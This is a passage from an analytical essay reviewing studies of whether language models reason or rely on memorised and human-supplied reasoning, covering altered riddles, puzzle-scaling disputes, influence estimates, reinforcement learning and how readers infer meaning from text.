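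To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that remembered more riddles also solved more of the originals. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This is strong evidence that remembered answers got in the way, and it shows that writers had supplied much of the reasoning behind the models' apparent cleverness on the original riddles.

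Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but altered versions misled it far less often. A model that has memorized a riddle therefore does not necessarily repeat the old answer. The study does not explain why the two models differed.

The comparison between people and models is not entirely even. The researchers excluded eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles the models knew. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might also say "the horse" without reading to the end, as happens with the question about Moses and the ark. Participants also saw both types of question in one sitting, which could alert them to the difference, while the models received each question separately.

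At least one answer in the key is also doubtful. The original riddle asks, "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars. Can you spell that without any R's?" The solution is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for no T's, and the key gives "No", because "that" contains a T. This answer still depends on the original trick, although the key counts it as a literal reading. But one doubtful item out of 30 could not produce a gap of 34 points.

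None of the nine models used a thinking mode, in which a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Fascendini and colleagues had tried it with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, but the responses took so long that the connection timed out. The results are therefore sound evidence about quick answers from models of early 2026, but they don't show how often the same models would notice the missing trick if they wrote a chain of thought first. Researchers have found comparable errors with altered stories about a character's false belief.

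### "None of the others"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that recalls the original answer can no longer select it, and to choose the new one for good reasons, it has to reject every other option. The study used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and 950 university entrance questions that had never been public.

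All the models lost accuracy. On the English MMLU questions, the scores included:

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Random guessing among four options would give 25%. The researchers also used Cohen's kappa, which sets guessing to zero. With C correct answers to N questions that have M options each:

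κ = (C/N − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% corresponds to a κ of about −0.21. A model that didn't know the answers would score around zero, so this one chose the right option less often than chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models had learned from exams that "none of the others" is seldom correct. That is a clear case of associative prediction, but it complicates the test. A model might reject the other three options for good reasons and still pick one of them because "none of the others" is so rarely right. A student who has taken many exams could make the same mistake.

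The average drop was 57% on the public questions and 50% on the private ones, which suggests some contamination. But the models had almost certainly never seen the private questions, so memorized answers to them cannot be the main cause of the 50% drop. Part of it must come from difficulty working by elimination, or from the bias against the unusual option.

The journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, January 2026), reports drops of 10% to 93% across 16 models. Models trained specifically for reasoning dropped much less than others, while size was a poor predictor of how much a model dropped. The paper describes differences between English and Spanish as minimal, whereas the earlier version treated smaller drops on translated questions as a further sign of contamination. The models in the 2025 table are now several generations old. The better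 results of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B suggest that newer reasoning models would do better still, but this would need to be tested.

### Less effort on longer problems

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) avoided contamination by generating new problems. Each prompt contained a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and the model had to decide whether the grammar could produce the string.

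In a very small grammar, the start symbol S might stand for A followed by B, where A stands for C followed by D, and B for E followed by F. If C, D, E and F stand for t43, t51, t66 and t72, the grammar can produce only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72". The correct answer is "yes" for that string and "no" for "t51 t43 t66 t72". The test used 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each type and strings of up to 50 symbols. The same method solves every problem, so the researchers could increase the difficulty without changing the task.

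Guessing gives 50%, because half of the score came from strings whose correct answer was "yes" and half from strings whose correct answer was "no". OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

A standard method for this task takes a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as many steps. As the strings got longer, the models' output grew at first, peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length, then shrank. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written steps of the three GPT-4.1 models. These models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but on longer ones they turned to guesses based on such things as the string's length.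 OpenAI hides the chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers inferred the same change in those models from their shrinking output.

They call this "quiet quitting". The phrase suggests a motive, which cannot be inferred from token counts. A user who sees only a final "yes" or "no" cannot tell whether the model worked out the answer.

These are failures of deduction by the second section's criterion, but only for long problems. A model that derives a five-symbol string correctly and guesses at a fifty-symbol one can apply the rules but does not keep applying them. Few people would work through 500 rules by hand either, and most would write a program or give up. The researchers tested OpenAI's models between 14 April and 1 May 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

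### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple researchers had reported the same decline in effort a year earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

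On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both types fell to zero. As puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

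Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He objected that the largest Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. If a move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13, and some models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet Apple counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen later explained that the paper had started as a joke and contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

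The limit on output length doesn't fully explain the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Their models still struggled at around eight disks, even though the 255 moves required fit easily within the limit. However, the models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, because textbooks have printed that program for decades.

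Compounding errors can account for part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish 31 moves 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Compounding doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of that crossing were rare in the training text, which seems the most likely explanation.

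Apple's results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without tools, and they did better on familiar puzzles than on unfamiliar ones of similar length. Bubeck replied that the results came from a training quirk in obsolete models. He may be right about the decline in effort, but the quirk would still have been a property of those models.

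### Is chain of thought a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University made the more general claim that chains of thought work only on problems like those in the training data. Since nobody outside the large developers knows exactly what their models trained on, Zhao's team trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial task.

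The models learned to transform strings of letters in written steps. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that LAMP became YNZC. Another rotated the letters, so that LAMP became AMPL. The models were almost perfect on the combinations of operations in their training data and close to zero on new ones. They also failed on strings slightly longer or shorter than those they had seen. Sometimes they wrote plausible steps followed by a wrong answer. A little further training on the new type of problem quickly restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had extended their patterns without learning the rules.

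The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in a blog post that little can be learned about large models from such tiny ones. Some abilities may appear only in bigger networks, and real chains of thought use ordinary language to consider alternatives and change course, while the letter task does not allow this. He also noted that people often rely on familiar templates, so a fair comparison would have to include people.

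Small model size alone cannot explain the mirage result, because other small networks have generalized well. Nadgir and colleagues' networks followed billions of paths absent from their training data, and Li and Webb's learned to use variables when their training data was diverse enough. The mirage models were trained on only a handful of letter operations, which offer little of that diversity. Their failure is good evidence that writing out steps does not guarantee general rules, but it does little to show that models with far more varied training lack such rules.

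"Outside the training distribution" is also hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. If problems are classified as inside or outside the distribution by whether the model solves them, no result could count against the claim. The claim can be tested only if researchers specify in advance which problems are new, as Zhao's team did for their own small models.

### High scores on hard problems

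FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

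Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the models' earlier failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems, as with Apple's river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve.

Contamination is less likely to explain this score than a score on GSM8K, because mathematicians wrote the problems for the test and most are not public. It is still possible, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. The test also checks only final answers, and a correct answer does not establish that the steps were valid, as a machine-checked proof would. Even so, problems like these usually require many dependent steps, and solving nearly all of them takes more than repeating stored solutions.

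A simple calculation shows how such a model could still fail on an altered riddle. Suppose that a model gives a remembered answer with probability m, and otherwise works the problem out correctly with probability s. The remembered answer is right for the original and wrong for the altered version:

accuracy on the original = m + (1 − m) × s

accuracy on the altered version = (1 − m) × s

Claude Opus 4.6's scores of 97.7% on the original riddles and 34.6% on the altered ones fit m = 0.63 and s = 0.94. On this reading, the model could work out nearly all the altered riddles but answered from memory almost two thirds of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, m is only 0.10 and s is 0.96. The real s may well differ between the two versions, so these values are only illustrative. But they show that a model that can reason may still score low on altered problems because it answers too early.

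A new research problem has no famous answer for the model to recall, so m is close to zero and the score depends on s. People find such a problem hard because of the knowledge and the number of steps it requires. An altered riddle takes almost no steps to solve, but its wording strongly suggests the wrong answer, and the model has to give one changed word more weight than everything it has learned about the original.

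The conditions also differ. Reasoning models can write at length on a mathematics problem, and their training rewarded correct answers to such problems. In the riddle study, models were asked to answer immediately and explain in one sentence. All the altered-problem studies described here predate GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether it still makes these mistakes.

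## Reasoning that comes from the people who wrote the training text and the prompt

When a model solves the cowboy riddle from memory, whoever invented the riddle did the reasoning. A model that works out a new problem may still be using a method it learned from thousands of worked solutions that people wrote, and users can give away much of an answer in how they phrase the prompt.

### How writing records reasoning

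A worked textbook solution records an inference almost completely. It lists what is given, then steps that each depend on earlier ones, then the result. Ordinary prose records less, but words such as "therefore", "because" and "unless" mark which statement supports which. After "The bakery was closed, so Ana bought her bread at the", a model that gives "station" a higher probability than "bakery" will usually have a lower loss. Training on many such sentences therefore rewards a model for learning what a shop being closed implies, even though the implication is never explained.

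Writers often present their ideas in a different order from the one in which they thought of them. They put conclusions before reasons, and mathematicians publish the finished proof without the failed attempts.

Writers also leave out steps they expect readers to supply. A proof may go from "n² is even" straight to "so n is even", without mentioning that the square of an odd number is odd. A system that supplies the missing step can predict the second statement better, even though the step is not in the text.

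Zelikman, Haber, Goodman and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, turned this into a training method. Their model reads ordinary web text and generates a short hidden "thought" after every token. *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning* (2024) explains that the model generates the thoughts for all positions in parallel, and that a small extra network sets how much each prediction draws on the thought. Training makes the model more likely to generate thoughts that improved its prediction of what the human writer wrote next.

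Suppose the model gives "even" a probability of 0.4 after "n² is even, so n is", and 0.8 if it first generates "odd times odd is odd". The loss on "even" falls from about 0.92 to 0.22, so training makes the model more likely to generate that thought.

After this training, which used neither test, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict, which is where a missing step should matter. This is good evidence that a model can learn from the gaps in ordinary writing, though 10.9% is a poor score. A thought can also improve prediction without matching the writer's own reasoning. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a later version that trains the model in stages until it can return to ordinary next-token prediction, without writing any thoughts.

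### Copying a conclusion and learning a procedure

The slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (5, 9) is (9 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 2. If a model answers "2" because its training text includes this problem and its answer, writers did the whole inference. If it learned how to calculate slopes from problems about other points, writers supplied only the procedure.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these happens. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For every answer, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence, meaning how much each had changed the probability of that answer.

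The exact way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive, so they estimated it:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the loss on the answer, and L for the loss on the document. The last factor describes how training on the document changes the parameters, and the first describes how sensitive the answer is to a change in each direction. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters.

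For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers missing from the sample do not fully explain these low figures, because a partial search found documents containing results of individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents were not among the influential ones.

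The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included at least one that gave the method as a formula or code, such as a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions each depended on different documents.

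The main weakness is the small sample. Five million documents come to about 2.5 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining text is more than 2,000 times as large. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but they think, probably rightly, that this is unlikely for elementary arithmetic. They also left out the later training on example answers and chose only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that are hard for a model.

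Influence estimates are disputed. Zhe Li and colleagues reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that such estimates did poorly on several tests. Ruis's team had checked theirs on a smaller scale by removing the most influential documents from a set of later training examples and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace (2025) instead searches the entire training text of the institute's own models for word-for-word matches with an answer. This search covers everything the model saw, but it can detect only copying.

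### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

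Weil deleted the announcement. Bubeck, who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature but pointed out that such searches are hard. A paper may prove a result in passing, in different terms from the question, and recognizing the match takes some skill. But mathematicians had done the reasoning in the proofs, and people then credited the model with it. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, differs because it really was unsolved.

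### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Reasoning models practise on problems with checkable answers, so they might develop methods that no writer gave them. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

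pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue's team compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. On several tests, the trained models were ahead with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training made existing solutions easier to reach without adding new ones. To see how the lead can reverse, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model solves only the first.

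One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck or through faulty steps. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue's team read some of the chains of thought and found valid ones for most of the hard problems they checked. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only correct answers whose reasoning another model also judged correct, the trained model still did better than the base model. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve problems it had previously failed at every attempt. Before that training, the model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so it was not a base model in Yue's sense.

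Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "already have" a solution. A model that samples at random gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. The comparison is informative only for numbers of attempts that someone might make. For a user who asks once, going from a 2% to a 90% success rate is a new ability in practice. Yue's results suggest that, in fairly short training runs on mathematics, the methods came mostly from pretraining, and so from human writers. They are weaker evidence about the much longer runs behind the leading models of 2026.

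### What intact grammar gives away

Researchers can also study what writers contribute by removing most of their words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with invented ones. They kept the word order, words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ed". One passage began, "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated it as a passage about federal law taking priority over state law in the United States.

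The nonsense version still contains much of the original's information. "Phlaint" replaces "law" all nine times, so the passage is clearly about two kinds of one thing. If a strith phlaint does something with a sprarb phlaint, one thing happens to the first and another to the second. Later, something "knelveed Splisk from gwiveing this phlaint", and few English verbs fit that pattern apart from "prevented", "barred" and "stopped". Few subjects have this structure. The original writer had worked out how the two kinds of law relate, and the nonsense version kept that argument, but the model had to infer what it was about.

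Gemini 3 Pro also recovered the topic when every content word was replaced with "BLANK". Its version named Massachusetts, as the original did, and grammar can't convey that. The passage came from materials for a 2020 paper, which may have been in the training text. Or the model might have associated the topic with a well-known 2001 Supreme Court case about tobacco advertising in Massachusetts, since it wrote about cigarette labels where the original had hearing aids. Either way, part of this translation probably came from memory.

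Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have relied on memory to translate one sports article, because the researchers tested it on the day the article appeared. The numbers were intact, and the model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards". But it named the wrong football teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". The translation reads well enough that someone who had not seen the original would have no reason to doubt it.

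Given an altered version of a recent Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. The change in output after this small causal intervention is evidence that the model was combining the clue with the structure of the text. However, the paper discusses only a few passages in detail. For another 150, it gives only a measure of overall similarity, which might not reveal a mistake like "steady growth".

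Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter response from the same week, credits the person behind the prompt, arguing that a model transforms text and that "the prompt is where the meaning is made". The structure did come from a human writer, but random strings had replaced "law" and "receptions" in the prompt, so the model must have supplied the subject from what it had learned. The newsletter also calls the result "a process of probabilities, not reason", but Millière and Buckner argue that describing the mechanism does not rule out reasoning. Still, these translations are guesses about what a passage probably meant, not deductions, and several were wrong.

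### Following the rules of an invented language

In these translations, the model could fall back on familiar English patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) made such patterns misleading. The title refers to a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per rule from each of five models or settings.

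One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for an ordinary story, some listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and others asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
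| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

If models merely repeated unusual material from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. Llama 3, the only model with no training after pretraining, used almost no rare pairs even when prompted to.

In a harder test, the task was to translate between two invented languages. The verb endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the ending of a past-tense verb would put the verb in the future tense. There were about 15 such requirements, and Qwen3 with thinking occasionally met all of them exactly.

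Performance fell sharply in a version that used mainly numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to the answer key, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. These models could apply unfamiliar rules, but most could do so only when the material looked familiar.

The researchers wrote the rules, and the models applied them in combinations that the training text is very unlikely to have contained. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have refuted the extreme view that surface statistics explain everything a model does, and they do not call what the models did reasoning.

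### What the questioner supplies

A user can also supply reasoning without meaning to. A user who asks "Why is the second argument invalid?" has already told the model that it is invalid. A worked example supplies a method, as the eight examples in Wei and colleagues' prompts did. Rejecting an answer rules it out, which leaves only one if two were possible.

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a discussion on LessWrong, began in 2020 with a series of interviews. The interviewer used a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3 and had the model play the physicist Stephen Hawking. He first asked what happens to a bullet shot straight up if gravity doesn't exist, and the model correctly answered that it never comes back. The model said that the bullet falls if there is gravity. He then asked what happens if gravity lasts three seconds and then stops forever, and the model again correctly answered that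 the bullet never comes back.

By then the interviewer had brought up both possible outcomes, and "gravity stops forever" closely resembles the first question. When he changed three seconds to five minutes, the model still said the bullet would fly away. He said this was wrong and restated the problem, and the model switched to the only other outcome. He then asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall, and the model answered about two minutes. Three seconds was too short and five minutes was long enough, so any time in between would have fit the conversation so far.

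The interviewer checked this answer. Two minutes of gravity reduces a bullet's upward speed by 9.8 × 120 = 1,176 metres per second, close to the speed of a bullet from a fast modern rifle, so he judged the answer roughly correct. But the speeds he looked up started at 120 metres per second for old muskets, so any answer from about 12 seconds to two minutes would have matched some gun. He had chosen the gun that fitted and done the calculation himself. The model then answered that the bullet would fall after two minutes and one second of gravity, but would fly away after three minutes. A model using a two-minute threshold would have given the same answer for both.

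The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, likewise got his answers from his questioners. But not all of GPT-3's answers came from the interviewer. In another conversation in the thread, the model wrote that three plates with one cookie each made eight cookies. It then wrote the questioner's next line itself, correcting the total to three.

Users could also reroll, which means discarding an answer and drawing a new one. For one question, the interviewer noted that only about 30% of the answers were decent. At that rate, five draws have an 83% chance of including at least one decent answer, and a transcript may show only that one. This is the pass@k formula again, but here a person picks out the good answer, and telling good answers from bad ones is part of the reasoning. The interviewer marked most of his rerolls, but many people who share conversations do not. Selection can also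 make a model look worse. One collection of questions from August 2020, meant to show GPT-3's limits, left out those that the same game had already answered sensibly.

These transcripts are now mainly useful as examples of what to look for. A later commenter gave the bullet problem to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote out the equations of motion and reached the right conclusion for three seconds of gravity. For five minutes of gravity, it worked out that the bullet would already be on its way down, but calculated a speed ten times too high.

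### Models as cultural technologies

If writers supply facts, methods and hints, a model may be best understood as a way of using what other people have worked out. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued for this view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Science, 2025). They think it is a mistake to see a model as an intelligent agent, and instead compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people draw on information that others have gathered.

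In a 2023 experiment, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot works because its base is round. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, while the models did much worse. The researchers took this as a sign that models pass on what people already know but are poor at finding new uses for things. That was a reasonable reading in 2023, though much stronger models have since appeared.

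Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas object to comparing language models with Wikipedia or a card catalogue, because neither can translate a text or diagnose a patient. Cybernetic Forests replies that these tasks do not require thinking. But even if a model does not think, it can still differ from a catalogue, which only directs people to answers someone has already written. A pocket calculator, for example, is also a cultural technology, but it does the addition itself.

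People also learn most of their procedures from others, including multiplication in columns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out that human mathematics depends on inherited numerals, notations and diagrams. If using a borrowed method kept an inference from counting as reasoning, very little human reasoning would count. Farrell and his co-authors could accept this, since they are mainly concerned with what kind of thing a model is and how societies should deal with it. They could add that somebody had to invent column multiplication, and that people test inherited methods against the world and change the ones that fail. Reinforcement learning gives models a limited form of that test in mathematics and programming, but much less of it in subjects where answers can only be checked against what other people have written.

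## What readers add when they make sense of a text

Readers supply missing steps in nearly everything they read, not only in mathematical proofs. They mostly do it without noticing, whether a person or a program wrote the text.

### Bridges between sentences

A short text might read, "Ana stood outside her flat in the rain. Her keys were on the kitchen table." Most readers conclude at once that Ana has locked herself out, although this is in neither sentence. To conclude this, a reader has to assume that the kitchen is in Ana's flat, the front door is locked, these keys open it and nobody is home to let her in. Psychologists call this a bridging inference because it connects a sentence to what came before. It is not a deduction, because both sentences could be true if Ana were waiting for a taxi with a spare key in her pocket.

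Readers infer connections between sentences even where nobody intended any. Suppose a program picks a first sentence at random from a list and always adds "The keys were on the kitchen table." After "Ana missed her train", readers will probably assume that she went back for her keys, and after "Ana's brother slept on the stairs", that he couldn't get in. The program has no information about trains or locks, so both explanations come from the reader.

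Clark and Haviland (1977), in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, describe how listeners connect a sentence to what they already know. In "The beer was warm", the speaker treats a particular beer as given, and the new information is that it was warm. The listener separates the two, searches memory for the beer and attaches the new information to it. If the listener remembers no such beer, they have to infer where it came from.

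Their experiments, first published in 1974, measured how long this takes. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they felt they had understood the second. In some pairs, the first sentence introduced the thing the second was about, as in "Horace got some beer out of the car." In others, readers had to work out the connection, as in "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car." Readers took an average of 835 milliseconds with the first kind of pair and 1,016 with the second.

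The repeated word "beer" might have caused the difference by itself. Clark and Haviland therefore ran a second experiment with first sentences like "Horace was especially fond of beer", which contains the word but doesn't introduce any particular beer. Readers still needed about 140 milliseconds longer when they had to infer how the sentences were connected.

Speakers rely on this ability all the time, because spelling everything out would be tedious. But few people can connect "George Washington was the father of our country" with "It was Olivia who kissed Oscar." What counts as a gap also depends on what the listener knows. In another example from Clark and Haviland, a speaker says that the moon was full again and that Max's victim this time was Maxine. This is baffling to a listener who doesn't know that Max is a werewolf.

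When listeners infer something to connect two sentences, they also assume the speaker believes it. After hearing "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too", they infer that the speaker believes all Democrats are honest. Listeners need not agree, since the inference, according to Clark and Haviland, becomes part of their picture of the speaker's world. This is useful when there is a speaker with opinions. But if a program had paired the two sentences at random, a reader would still form a belief about what the author thinks of Democrats.

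### How readers settle on one interpretation

"Beer" could bring many things to mind, yet readers of the picnic sentences quickly arrive at the same idea. Walter Kintsch's 1988 construction-integration model explains this in two stages. In construction, the words of a text form simple statements, which activate related knowledge, relevant or not. In integration, ideas that go together strengthen each other, while those that do not fit the context lose their activation. Kintsch (2005) explains in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension* that earlier theories assumed a ready-made outline, such as the usual course of a restaurant visit, let only relevant inferences through. In his model, such an outline is one influence among many.

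A small network with invented numbers illustrates the process. Two ideas, "picnic supplies" and "beer", come from the text and start with an activation of 1. Two others, "drinks packed for a picnic" and "brewery", come from the reader's knowledge and start at 0. "Drinks packed for a picnic" is linked to both text ideas, "brewery" is linked only to "beer", and the two ideas from the reader's knowledge compete. In each round, an idea's new activation is its old activation plus the activations of the ideas linked to it, minus that of its competitor, if it has one. Negative results become 0, and all results are then divided by the largest to keep them between 0 and 1.

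| Round | Picnic supplies | Beer | Packed drinks | Brewery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 |
| After many rounds | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

The brewery drops out, and the strongest idea at the end is one that the text never mentioned.

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, separate the textbase, which represents what a text expresses, from the situation model, which combines the textbase with what the reader already knows. Readers of "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log" conclude that the turtle was above the fish. Kintsch and Rawson think that most people reach this conclusion by picturing the scene, although they could also apply a rule about "above" and "under". On their account, skilled reading is closer to perception than to problem solving, and people reason analytically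 only when ordinary understanding breaks down. This would explain why readers rarely notice how much they add to a text, including when they read the written steps of reasoning models.

### The assumption of a cooperative author

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people look for a connection because speakers and listeners normally cooperate, so a listener takes each remark to be what the conversation needs at that point. If a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers "There is a garage around the corner", the driver infers that the garage is open and sells petrol, because the answer would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this a conversational implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes as something a hearer can work out from how a speaker said something rather than from what the speaker said.

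The assumption that a speaker is cooperating can mislead people. Clark and Haviland give the example of someone who says "It's such a lovely day today" during a storm. A listener who can see the storm takes the remark as irony, but one who cannot see it concludes that the weather is fine, because nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating. A reader of a program's output is often in the same position as the listener who cannot see the storm.

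In *The Role of the Reader* (1979), Umberto Eco called a text a "lazy (or economic) mechanism" that depends on meaning added by its reader. Videla applies this account to language models in *Echoes of Intelligence*, using the example of a story that begins with a pretty young princess called Snow White. Readers use their knowledge of words to infer that she is probably a woman, and they connect a later "she" with her. "Once upon a time" leads them to expect a fairy tale, so they ignore most of what they know about real monarchies. They keep other facts in reserve, such as that poison harms people, in case they become relevant.

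Readers also imagine an author with certain knowledge and aims, whom Eco called the Model Author. They construct this figure from the text, and it is distinct from the person who wrote it. Videla argues that this goes wrong with language models, since no author's intention lies behind their text. But readers construct a Model Author for every text, so their doing it with a language model's output shows neither that a mind produced the output nor that the model did nothing.

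### ELIZA's keywords

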